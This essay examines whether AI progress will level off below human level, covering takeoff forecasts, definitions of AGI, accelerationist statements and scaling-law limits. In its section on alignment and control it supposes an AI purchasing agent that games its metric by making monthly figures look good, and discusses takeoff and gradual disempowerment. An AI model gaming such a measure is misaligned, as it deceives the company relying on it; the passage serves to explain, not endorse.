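# Will AI progress level off below human level, and would slow progress keep AI aligned? The accelerationist case examined

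## What plateau, takeoff, human level and alignment mean

In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), accelerationists want companies and governments to develop the technology faster, or with fewer restraints, than its critics would like. Some accelerationists also expect AI's abilities to level off before they match people's, or to rise so gradually that society can adapt and stay in charge. The critics mostly expect AI to surpass people, perhaps soon and perhaps quickly, and many of them fear that nobody will be able to control the result.

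Both camps use their key terms loosely. "Slow" means three years to one writer and a century to another, and a system that one researcher considers human-level falls far short by another's standard. These differences explain much of the apparent disagreement and some of the apparent agreement.

### Plateau

A plateau is a lasting levelling-off of AI abilities. "Lasting" carries most of the weight, because several other things look just like a plateau while they are going on. Progress can slow down without ending. It can stall for some years between breakthroughs. Or one method can run out while a different one takes over. Suppose that someone rates the best AI system of each year on an invented scale, where 100 stands for a skilled person across all cognitive work:

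| | Year 0 | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 8 | Year 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plateau | 10 | 30 | 50 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Slower growth | 10 | 30 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 65 |
| Pause between breakthroughs | 10 | 30 | 50 | 55 | 55 | 85 |
| New method replaces old | 10 | 30 | 50 | 55 | 75 | 95 |

In all four cases, an observer in year 6 sees the same steep climb followed by a bend. With a plateau, the line then stays flat for good. With slower growth, it keeps rising at a quarter of the old pace and still reaches 100, in year 24. The pause matches the plateau exactly until year 8 and then jumps. In the bottom row, two S-shaped curves overlap. The old method tops out at 55, a newer one that scored badly at first overtakes it, and the best available system hardly stops improving. A bend in the curve is therefore weak evidence of a plateau, and anyone who predicts one also needs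 a reason why the flat stretch should last.

Overlapping curves matter a lot for AI because several methods drive progress at once. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, lists four. Pretraining teaches a model to predict huge amounts of text and other data. Reinforcement learning rewards it for succeeding at tasks. Test-time compute is extra computing power that lets a model reason for longer before it answers, and agent scaffolding is the software through which a model uses tools and works through a long job. In March 2025 Todd forecast that all four would keep producing gains through 2028, and in October 2026 he judged that so far they had. If pretraining alone levelled off, a researcher who tracked only the gains from bigger pretraining runs would report a plateau, even though a customer who looked at finished work might notice no slowdown.

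Progress can also appear to level off because of the test used to measure it. No system can score above 100% on an exam, so a test designed for people can't be used to compare strong models once they reach the top score. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) avoids this problem with tests that are modelled on standard cognitive tests but whose difficulty rises far beyond human limits.

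Almost everyone accepts that AI must level off somewhere, but a plateau only helps the accelerationist case if it is below human level and lasts. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a theoretical ceiling far above human level, "universal AI", which is an idealised agent with the highest possible score on a mathematical measure of intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. The measure adds up how well an agent does across all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones.

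### Takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A slow takeoff lasts years and produces useful intermediate systems, while a fast one takes days to months. Most people picture takeoff being driven by recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build its own successor.

The term "slow takeoff" now refers to a much shorter period than it once did. In the book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used it for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, he called a takeoff of months or years "moderate" and one of minutes to days "fast". Today the standard example of a slow takeoff lasts a few years. Because the debate has mostly dropped Bostrom's scale, readers who take "slow" to mean generations are likely to misunderstand it.

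Tom Davidson's model is the usual source for the "few years". In 2023 Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave a median estimate of about three years to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. People often retell this as "from 20% of jobs to 100% of jobs", which overstates it a little. Davidson weighted tasks by their economic value in 2020, and "readily" meant that organisations could profitably make the switch within a year if they treated it as a priority, so actual job losses could lag well behind.

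The calculation divides a distance by a speed. Davidson measured both in "effective compute", which is the product of the quality of the algorithms, the computing power a dollar buys, and the dollars spent on the largest training run. He guessed that AI able to do every cognitive task would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. He first assumed that only human investment drove progress, in which case effective compute would grow about threefold a year and cover that distance in eight years. Modelling the bottlenecks in human investment more carefully raised the estimate to twelve years. It fell to five when he let AI take over a growing share of the research on software and chips. Allowing for uncertainty in the inputs brought the median down to three, partly because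 AI research might be easier to automate than the rest of the economy. The feedback from AI to AI research therefore accounts for more than half of the drop from twelve years to three. Davidson remained very uncertain, giving a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than twenty years.

This forecast dates from 2023, and its median date for AI that can do all cognitive tasks was 2043, well over a decade later than some heads of AI labs now expect. Davidson assumed that some amount of compute would be enough to reach human level with methods like the current ones, so his result is no evidence against a plateau. The three years cover only the period *up to* human level. His best guess for the time from there to AI that far surpasses people, which is takeoff in the strict sense, was less than one year, so whether the forecast counts as slow or fast depends on the starting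 point.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, drew a different contrast, based on whether weaker AI systems would transform the world before very powerful ones arrived. In his test for a slow takeoff, which AI Impacts also quotes, world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now, and doubling in one year requires 100%. The upheaval therefore starts earlier in Christiano's slow takeoff than in a fast one, because very capable AI systems have already remade the economy by the time anyone builds a superhuman one.

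*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out a flaw in Christiano's test, which can classify steady technical progress as a fast takeoff. If AI accounts for 1 unit of a 100-unit world economy and quadruples every year, while everything else grows by 3%, total output runs 100, 106, 121, 172, 367. The AI sector's growth rate never changes. Yet when output first doubles within a single year, it has risen by less than 80% over the four years before, so the takeoff counts as fast. Economic statistics may therefore give very little warning even when the technology improves smoothly.

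### Human level

Plateaus and takeoffs are both measured against a human level, which people have defined in several ways. Human-level AI is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *AGI*, a short survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, traces one definition to 1997, when the term meant systems that rival the human brain and could do the work of human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *From AGI to ASI* uses the median human as its standard. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult, and scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, though both models have since been superseded.

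Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, distinguishes "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, from "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human cognition, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. Superintelligence lies beyond full AGI. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he proposes testing for minimal AGI by first checking that the system passes a broad set of ordinary human cognitive tasks. Teams of people with full access to its workings must then spend months looking for such a task that it cannot do, and find none. In December 2025 Legg gave a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, with full AGI three to six years later. Digg reported in November 2026 that he had provisionally raised his estimate for minimal AGI to 65%.

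Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder, defines AGI much more strictly. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and that he suggests an "Einstein Test" in which a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hardly any human could pass, but the test would show whether a system can find a deep idea that nobody has yet written down, which ordinary exams don't measure. In October 2026 Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, having said three to five earlier in the year.

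What a plateau below human level would mean depends on whether we use Legg's lower bar or Hassabis's test. If AI levels off for good once it can do everything a competent accountant, programmer or analyst does, but never originates a theory like Einstein's, it will have passed Legg's bar for minimal AGI and will compete with most knowledge workers, while still falling short of human level by Hassabis's standard. An accelerationist who predicts that AI "won't reach human level" could then be right by Hassabis's standard and badly wrong by Legg's. The more useful working definition lies between the two and counts AI as human-level when it can do the full range of human cognitive work about as well as people do.

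Any such line is hard to draw for current systems because their abilities are so uneven. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* adapted parts of the WAIS-IV, a standard adult intelligence test, for AI models that handle both text and images. The models scored at or above the 98th percentile of people on verbal comprehension and working memory, but below the 1st on perceptual reasoning, which includes visual puzzles. An average of these scores would not describe any actual ability of the system. In February 2026, Hassabis similarly said in Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* that the models were impressive but sometimes failed at simple mathematics. The launch essay of the DeepMind Institute, a forum for writing on AGI that Legg and Hassabis help to direct, acknowledged in September 2026 that systems still fail at some basic tasks. The essay also predicted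 that those gaps would close soon, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) responds to this unevenness with a taxonomy of human cognition, so that researchers can compare AI with people ability by ability. It finds that existing tests miss much of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with human performance, so honest observers can disagree about how far below human level AI is today. AI could also become far better than people at writing software, the skill that matters most for recursive self-improvement, long before it matches them at everything.

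### Alignment, control and good outcomes

Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. An AI agent that does a company's purchasing is aligned if it pursues the cheap, reliable supply the company wants. If training has instead taught it to make the monthly figures look good, it is misaligned, even in months when both goals lead to the same purchases.

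Control is people's power to notice what a system does, overrule it and shut it down. The company could keep a misaligned purchasing agent under control with audits and a spending limit. It could also have an aligned agent that it can't control, which works out well only as long as the agent stays aligned. Legg was talking about control when he told the *Financial Times*, in remarks that Constantin relayed, that AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls. Society can "stay in charge" of badly aligned AI for a while, so evidence that people still have control does not establish alignment.

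Neither property guarantees a good result for society. An aligned agent will serve a fraudster as faithfully as it serves a hospital. If every company hands purchasing, then hiring, then strategy to obedient agents, people may end up with little say over the economy even though no AI system ever defied an instruction. This step-by-step loss of influence is called gradual disempowerment, and better alignment techniques alone would not prevent it.

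### How the forecasts fit together

If AI progress levelled off permanently below human level, there would be no takeoff, slow or fast. "AI will plateau" and "takeoff will be slow" are therefore rival forecasts. A person can reasonably be unsure between them, with, say, 30% on a plateau and 50% on a slow takeoff, but nobody can expect both. People who want to reassure an audience often conflate them because both sound like reasons not to worry. Ten more years of steady, unspectacular gains would fit a slow takeoff but would be strong evidence against a plateau.

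A temporary plateau can be followed by any kind of takeoff, including a fast one. Factories keep making chips while researchers are stuck, building up a stock of unused computing power that researchers call a compute overhang. If someone then finds a better method, it can immediately use all of that computing power, so the sharpest jump might come right after a long plateau.

Speed and safety also need separate arguments. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* concludes that a slow takeoff is on the whole more likely to end well, but not unambiguously safer, since AI would already have brought massive economic and probably social change before any system became superhuman. A low enough plateau would by itself remove the dangers that depend on superhuman AI. The argument that a slow takeoff will keep us safe requires that takeoff be slow, that slowness keep AI aligned,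 and that people remain capable of running their own affairs while AI spreads through their institutions. If each of these has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is about one half.

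## What accelerationists have said about the future of AI

The best-known accelerationists have seldom predicted a plateau. Effective accelerationism (e/acc), the online movement that argues for the fastest possible technological progress, began with the expectation that AI would keep advancing. Other accelerationists have denied that AI will take off suddenly, or that human-level AI is close. These denials are easily mistaken for predictions that AI will level off, so the wording and date of each statement matter.

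### The founding e/acc texts

A Twitter account called Beff Jezos announced e/acc in May 2022. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, the replies ranged from approval to confusion about what the word meant, and the political scientist Samo Burja lamented that accelerationism had become a buzzword. *Forbes* revealed in December 2023 that Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google, was behind the account.

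Verdon, writing as beff, set out the reasoning in July 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. He started from a theory in physics that matter in a flow of energy tends to rearrange itself to capture more of that energy and turn it into entropy, or disorder. Living things are good at this, and by copying themselves they do more of it. Intelligence helps further, because a creature that recognises patterns can find more resources. Verdon extended the idea to companies and states, which he treated as larger organisms, and to capitalism, which he considered a form of intelligence that directs resources to whatever is useful to civilisation. He argued that governments can't steer such a process well, because they see only part of a chaotic system and rely on crude models of it, and that they tend to suppress variety, which makes the system adapt more slowly.

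Verdon called the destination of this process its "asymptotic limit" and identified it with the "technocapital singularity", an imagined end point at which technology and capital have driven each other's growth far beyond today's civilisation. The phrase could suggest a plateau, since a curve approaches an asymptote without passing it, but any such plateau would be far above human level. Verdon expected consciousness to move to non-biological hardware and spread to the stars, and he wrote that science, technology and intelligence "still have very far to go". Studio Dirt quotes the movement's aim as "to maximize the probability of the technocapital singularity", which suggests that the movement did not expect the technology to stall soon.

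Verdon did not rely on slow progress for safety either. He expected competition to favour higher forms of intelligence, and thought that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose out to conscious ones. A reader commenting on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* traced the main disagreement between e/acc and its critics to whether they believe in the "inherently aligning behavior of markets". Someone who believes in it can welcome a fast takeoff as readily as a slow one.

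Even if the physics is right, we can't infer from it how fast AI will improve or that anyone is obliged to help. A reader made the second point in a comment on Verdon's post by imagining a doctor who leaves a woman's cancer untreated because the will of the universe is that her nutrients return to the ecosystem.

### Marc Andreessen's takeoff and his ceiling

Marc Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI. In 2023 he put "e/acc" in his social media profile, and that October he published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, in which he declared that "we are poised for an intelligence takeoff" (Andreessen, 2023). He endorsed Ray Kurzweil's Law of Accelerating Returns, which holds that technological advances speed up further advances. He wanted to put intelligence and energy in a feedback loop and "drive them both to infinity". He believed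 that slowing AI down would cause deaths, and he called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

Andreessen's talk of "takeoff" is less of a technical forecast than it sounds. He meant an expansion of "our capabilities", those of people and machines combined, and he gave no dates. The manifesto's phrase "no upper bound" describes a chain in which productivity raises wages, wages raise demand and demand raises supply. He added that techno-optimists are not utopians and that change happens only at the margin. Most of this could come true with AI that never matched people, as long as it kept making them more productive, but the manifesto can't fairly be read as predicting a plateau.

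About a year later, Andreessen sounded different. On a podcast released on 5 November 2024, he said that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had been far ahead of its rivals two years earlier, but that six models were now on a par with it. "They're sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities," he added, as Observer (2024) reported. (*AI is hitting a wall* (2024) has "kind of" instead of "sort of".) His partner Ben Horowitz said that OpenAI's models had improved less from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 than in the steps before, and that "we've really slowed down in terms of the amount of improvement."

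The two men were describing different things. Six rivals can catch up with a former leader while the whole group is still improving. Horowitz's comparison is better evidence of a slowdown because it covers one company's models over time, although it rests on a single disappointing step.

Andreessen also attributed the ceiling to a shortage of training data. Developers train big models on nearly everything people have put on the internet, and, as he put it, "there's just literally only so much of that" (quoted in Berger, 2024, *‘We’re running out of human knowledge’ to train AI*). The research group Epoch AI had projected that developers would run out of public text between 2026 and 2032. But on the same podcast, Andreessen described a way around the shortage that AI companies were already using, which was to hire thousands of programmers, doctors and lawyers to write out answers by hand for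 models to learn from. His "ceiling" was thus a limit on one source of training data at one moment, and his firm kept investing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to similar reports that month by posting that "there is no wall".

By April 2026 Andreessen was talking about recent breakthroughs in reasoning, coding agents and self-improvement, according to the summary of an interview in a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026). He still expected the world to change more slowly than either utopians or doomers think, but he now attributed this to "the messy reality of 8 billion people". That is a claim about how fast people adopt AI, so it would hold even if the technology itself never slowed down.

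### David Sacks's post of August 2025

In August 2025, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5, the technology investor David Sacks posted on X what is probably the clearest short statement of the reassuring view. He was then the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*. The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the whole post with approval in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*.

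"The Doomer narratives were wrong," Sacks began, referring to the prediction that the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave the others behind and soon become a godlike superintelligence. Some people did predict that, but people also worry about other scenarios. Paul Christiano, for example, expected a slow takeoff and still worked on alignment.

Sacks observed that the leading models were clustering around similar scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. This is evidence against the idea that one company had already pulled far ahead, but it doesn't show how fast the models are improving. If five companies score between 50 and 54 on a test one year and between 80 and 84 the next, their scores are as tightly clustered as before, even though all of them have improved enormously.

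The companies also kept leapfrogging one another with new releases, which, he wrote, "shouldn't be possible if one achieves rapid take-off". This shows that no company had achieved one by August 2025, because rivals could not pass a company whose AI was improving itself explosively. But people who expect a fast takeoff mostly expect it to start once AI can do AI research about as well as people can, so they would also predict ordinary competition before that point. Leapfrogging is also poor evidence for a plateau, since each company has to beat the previous best to take the lead.

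Sacks also said that models were specialising in personality, modes, coding and mathematics, whereas the doomers had expected one model to become all-knowing. This is his weakest point, because a company that trains its model mainly for coding will get a model that is good at coding, whatever the limits of the technology. A model that specialises in coding could even bring recursive self-improvement closer.

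Sacks wrote that AI models were "still at zero in terms of setting their own objective function", meaning that they don't choose their own goals. People have to supply context, write detailed prompts, check the output and repeat the process until the result is useful. He borrowed the investor Balaji Srinivasan's phrase that AI works "middle-to-middle", not end to end, with people at both ends. Sacks concluded from this that apocalyptic predictions of job loss were "as overhyped as AGI itself".

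Here Sacks confused who sets the goal with how much of the work the machine does. An AI system that works on one instruction for ten minutes sets none of its own objectives, and neither does a later system that works on one instruction for a month. Both score zero on Sacks's measure, even though the human share of the work has shrunk to almost nothing. A takeoff doesn't require AI to choose its own goals, because a company can tell its models to build a better model.

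None of these claims is a forecast that AI will level off, and Sacks was careful not to make one. "None of this is to gainsay the progress," he wrote, and he reported strong improvement in quality, usability and value for money at all the top companies. He also wrote that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". Cowen didn't take Sacks to be forecasting a plateau either. Cowen was pleased with GPT-5, and thought only that it was evidence against the more extreme scenarios, both utopian and destructive. Sacks also argued that competition keeps power balanced between several companies, but that point concerns who controls AI rather than how capable it becomes.

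### Sriram Krishnan and "imminent" AGI

Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, went further than Sacks in the same weeks. He wrote that "this notion of imminent AGI has been a distraction and harmful" and was "now effectively proven wrong" (quoted in Zvi, 2025, *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*). People often repeat his view as "AGI has been disproven", but his claim about "imminent" AGI is much narrower, and he didn't define "imminent".

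Zvi, a prolific commentator on AI, replied that the claim was reasonable if "imminent" meant within six months or perhaps a year, but wrong if it meant within a few years. The only evidence he had seen Krishnan offer was GPT-5, which was a small step over OpenAI's most recent models but a very large one over GPT-4. OpenAI had released several models in between, so each step looked small. Another commentator, Prinz, pointed out that the name was arbitrary. OpenAI could have called its o3 model "GPT-5" four months earlier, or waited about four months and used the name for the stronger system that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The technology would have been the same, but the public verdict on AGI might have been very different.

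*AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) reported that Altman now called AGI "not a super-useful term", and that Sacks and the AI researcher Andrew Ng called it overhyped. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, suspected Altman of trying to avoid regulation. Someone who calls AGI overhyped thinks that people expect too much or expect it too soon, but could still expect human-level AI in 2030.

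Accelerationists disagreed about the next few years. Jason Calacanis, who hosts the *All-In* podcast with Sacks, predicted that Amazon would replace all its factory workers and drivers with robots before 2030, and later said 2035. Zvi thought both dates were absurd without AGI, and wondered whether Sacks or Krishnan would dismiss their friend's forecast as already disproven.

His more serious complaint was that officials defended a narrow claim about the next year or so, then made policy as if AGI were certain to be decades away. If he is right, their policy relied on something close to a belief in a plateau, even though nobody had stated or defended that belief.

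### What Sacks said in 2026

Sacks left his White House post in March 2026 but kept a leading role on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. In June he warned that overregulation could erase the United States' lead over China, which he put at only six to nine months, according to Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. This argument for speed is hard to reconcile with a plateau. If AI were about to level off, China would reach the same level six to nine months after the United States, whatever the US government decided, and the lead would matter little.

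In September the chief executive of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk supported him. Sacks told the companies to go ahead and slow down. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he wrote that they could avoid superintelligence simply by agreeing among themselves not to create it. He objected to what they wanted in return, which he described as a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and an approval process that would override product liability. Sacks may have been granting the companies' premise only for the sake of argument, but someone confident of a plateau had an easier reply, that they couldn't build superintelligence anyway.

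He took the same position in interviews the following Monday. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he suggested that fears of harm from AI were overblown, saying, "I think this is becoming a panic." According to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting, he opposed an industry-wide slowdown but accepted some narrow regulation. He thought standards for transparency and audits were a good idea, as long as the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies.

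In the same interview, Sacks described the AI industry as a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic, which undercuts his 2025 post. Thirteen months earlier, he had taken comfort in the vigorous competition among five major American companies and warned that winner-take-all markets were more likely to produce "Orwellian outcomes". He had also said at the time that things could change.

### People who break the pattern

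Wanting fast AI progress and expecting it to plateau are separate positions, and some people hold only one of them. Matthew Barnett wants AI developed quickly because he expects it to match humans. He co-founded Mechanize, a company that makes training environments for AI agents. In 2025 it announced that it was working towards the full automation of the economy, which it could not achieve if AI levelled off below human level. Barnett expects full automation to take years or decades, and he stresses how faster growth and better medicine would benefit people alive today. He also doubts that the risk of misaligned AI makes rapid development reckless.

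Thane Ruthenis holds roughly the reverse combination. Commenting on Zvi's essay in September 2025, he wrote that he had tried the leading models on mathematical research and programming, and was surer than ever that large language models would not scale to AGI. He still put about 20% on a group of outcomes in which they transform the world or even wipe out humanity, because a good enough imitation of general intelligence could be as dangerous as the real thing. For example, an unfathomably large table could list what an intelligent being would do in every possible situation. The table would contain no thought, but a machine that followed it would behave just like that being. Ruthenis doubted that anyone could afford a language model big enough to come close, but he agreed that policy should be largely the same whether or not such models count as true AGI.

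Some people who have doubts about AGI are not accelerationists, and they favor caution for different reasons. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects language models to level off and worries about a different kind of AI that might follow. Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, told Goldman that AI "isn't there yet", but that companies aiming to build systems smarter than any human were doing something dangerous. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* treats the promise of imminent AGI as a story that helps AI companies win arguments, and opposes the industry's current direction for that reason.

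### How fair the attribution is

| | Expected ceiling | Expected speed | Reason for wanting acceleration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verdon | None near human level | As fast as markets allow; no dates | To spread intelligence and consciousness |
| Andreessen | None in 2023; a shared ceiling for the models of late 2024 | "Intelligence takeoff" (2023); slow change in society (2026) | Economic growth and saved lives |
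| Sacks | None stated | Strong progress without a rapid takeoff | The lead over China; competition instead of central control |
| Krishnan | None stated | No imminent AGI | None given with the remark |
| Barnett | None below human level | Years or decades | Growth and medicine for people alive today |
| Ruthenis and Byrnes | Language models fall short of AGI; other methods may not | Uncertain | They want caution |

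It is fair to say that Sacks and Barnett expect slow or gradual progress, and that Andreessen has expected slow or gradual change in society since 2026. None of these accelerationists expects AI to level off below human level. Andreessen's remark of November 2024 comes closest, but it was about the models of that year. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI runs on, made a similar remark about AI at the time. Berger quotes him as telling an audience in October 2024 that "AI has no possibility of doing what we do", but he began the sentence with "As we speak".

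All of these are prominent people speaking in public, and their followers may well believe other things. E/acc probably has no common doctrine. Verdon wrote that only "parts of e/acc" were post-humanist, and the label soon split into variants such as d/acc, Vitalik Buterin's name for speeding up defensive technologies first. Some people who use the label look forward to non-human successors. More seem to expect AI to bring the kind of benefits earlier technologies brought, such as better medicine and higher incomes. Others mainly fear that regulation would hand control of AI to governments or a few big companies. Someone who thinks of AI as one more useful technology may assume, without having considered the question, that it will never match people. That assumption is probably the most common form of the plateau belief among accelerationists, but quotations from their leaders can't show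 whether other accelerationists hold it.

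## Reasons to expect AI progress to level off

Few prominent accelerationists have predicted a plateau, but researchers who know the technology well have given several reasons to expect one. Their arguments concern shrinking returns from larger models, shortages of text, chips, electricity or money, and abilities that language models may lack at any size. Most people who make these arguments don't conclude that AI as a whole will stop below human level.

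### Diminishing returns to scale

During pretraining, a language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Developers score its predictions with a number called the loss, which is high when the actual text surprises the model. Bigger models with more training text have a lower loss, and the improvement follows a fairly regular curve that researchers call a scaling law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form. With compute as the input, it is

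L(C) = L∞ + A × C⁻ᵅ

where L is the loss, C is compute, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute can get below, because nobody can predict every word another person will write. Everything above the floor is reducible loss, which shrinks in proportion to compute raised to the power of minus α.

Because the scaling exponent α is small, large increases in compute reduce the loss only slightly. *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (Succi, Coveney and Hansen, 2026) puts α between 0.05 and 0.10 for most language models. If α is 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. At that value, halving the reducible loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times.

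| Compute | Reducible loss left, α = 0.05 | Reducible loss left, α = 0.10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 89% | 79% |
| 100 | 79% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 25% |

Steady gains therefore depend on exponential growth in compute. Suppose α is 0.05, and a company starts with one unit of compute and adds one more each year. In the first year its compute doubles and the reducible loss falls by 3.4%. In the tenth year its compute grows from ten units to eleven, and the reducible loss falls by only 0.5%. To keep up the first year's pace, the company would have to double its compute every year.

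Succi and his co-authors accept that there is no "wall", by which they mean a point where more data would make models worse, but they call the situation unsustainable because of the energy it takes. To explain the small exponents, they use a theory by Sharma and Kaplan. Suppose it takes d independent numbers to describe a piece of text, so that each text is a point in d-dimensional space. Halving the gaps between known points takes 2ᵈ times as many points and, in this theory, cuts the error to a sixteenth, which gives an exponent of about 4/d. For language models d is around 100, so the exponent is about 0.04. If the theory is right, the slow returns come from the complexity of the data, and better engineering may not change them.

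How bad the returns are depends heavily on the floor, the part of the loss that comes from things nobody could predict. Critics told Succi and colleagues that the small exponents appear only because researchers ignore this floor. Under a rival estimate called Chinchilla scaling, the exponent is about one third for model size and for data. Halving the reducible loss then takes eight times as much of each, or roughly 64 times the compute, far less than a million. Succi's group replied that in large models the floor makes up so much of the loss that the total hardly falls any more. That is true, but a model loses nothing useful by failing to learn what nobody could predict. The reply better supports a different argument for a plateau, that a model close to the floor has little left to learn from predicting text.

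*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) illustrates the uncertainty with one set of training runs. A power law fitted without a floor on the loss gave an exponent of 0.044, which means halving the loss takes about 7 million times the compute. A fit with a floor gave 0.065, which means halving the loss above the floor takes about 43,000 times the compute. Neither curve fitted very well, because the exponent fell from about 0.115 in small runs to 0.032 in large ones. Returns may therefore shrink faster than a single power law suggests, and such a law is not reliable a million-fold beyond the data.

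Researchers might also improve the constant A. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that better model designs or better data change A while leaving the exponent fixed. If so, these improvements can't change how quickly the returns to compute diminish, but even a modest one can replace a lot of compute. With α at 0.05, lowering A by 11% does as much as using ten times the compute. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, new training techniques and better data make models of a given quality about three times cheaper to develop each year. That helps a lot, but it will continue only if researchers keep finding new techniques.

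### Why a falling loss says little about useful ability

The loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, most of which are easy or unimportant. When a model starts getting the decisive digit in a calculation right, its average loss hardly falls, but its answer goes from useless to correct. Useful work also tends to require many correct steps in a row, so a small gain in accuracy can matter more than it seems.

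*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) turns that second point into a formula. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, it completes t steps with probability pᵗ. The number of steps it can complete half the time is ln(0.5)/ln(p), which is about 7 at 90% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Judged by accuracy alone, progress seems to slow, from a gain of nine points to a gain of less than one, but the number of steps grows about tenfold each time.

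The formula assumes that every step is equally hard and that the model never corrects itself, so Sinha's group also ran an experiment. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Almost every model got the first turn right, which showed that they could do a single step. Yet even the best model in this first experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns, and smaller ones did so sooner. Models also made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier mistakes. Larger models still had this problem, but letting models reason before answering fixed it. Reasoning models could also complete more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3, without reasoning, could not complete four, while its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, completed over 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

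This is the best reply to the argument from diminishing returns, but compounding alone doesn't defeat it. In the formula, the length of task a model can manage roughly doubles when its error rate halves. If error rates fell only as fast as reducible loss, then with α at 0.05 each doubling would still take a million times the compute. Yet Sinha's group notes that in METR's tests on software tasks, the length of task that models could complete was doubling about every seven months. Errors must have been falling far faster than bigger pretraining runs alone could explain, and reasoning and reinforcement learning are the obvious candidates. So although the power law is good evidence that pretraining gives slowly diminishing returns, it is poor evidence about AI progress as a whole.

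### Running out of text

The supply of written text limits pretraining. Epoch AI projected that developers would run out of public text between 2026 and 2032, so the shortage may already have begun. Once it begins, the returns from pretraining get worse than the power law for compute suggests, because a larger model needs more data to make use of its size.

Developers can get around the shortage of human text with reinforcement learning, which needs no new text as long as a program can check the model's answers. This works well in mathematics and software, where checking is quick and easy and people can generate millions of problems. It works less well in fields such as diplomacy or running a company, where nobody knows for years whether a decision was good. The data limit therefore suggests uneven progress, with a slowdown in fields where success is hard to check.

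Reinforcement learning started out using little compute, so AI companies could increase its share very quickly. Once it uses most of the available chips, it can grow only as fast as the chip supply does. According to Epoch AI, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could keep scaling it up at their current rate for only another one or two years, and that period is now nearly over. Headline scores have yet to show a slowdown. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 beat the earlier trend on Epoch's index of AI abilities in autumn 2026.

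### Chips and electricity

The supply of AI chips is still growing fast, but more slowly than in 2023. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimate that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

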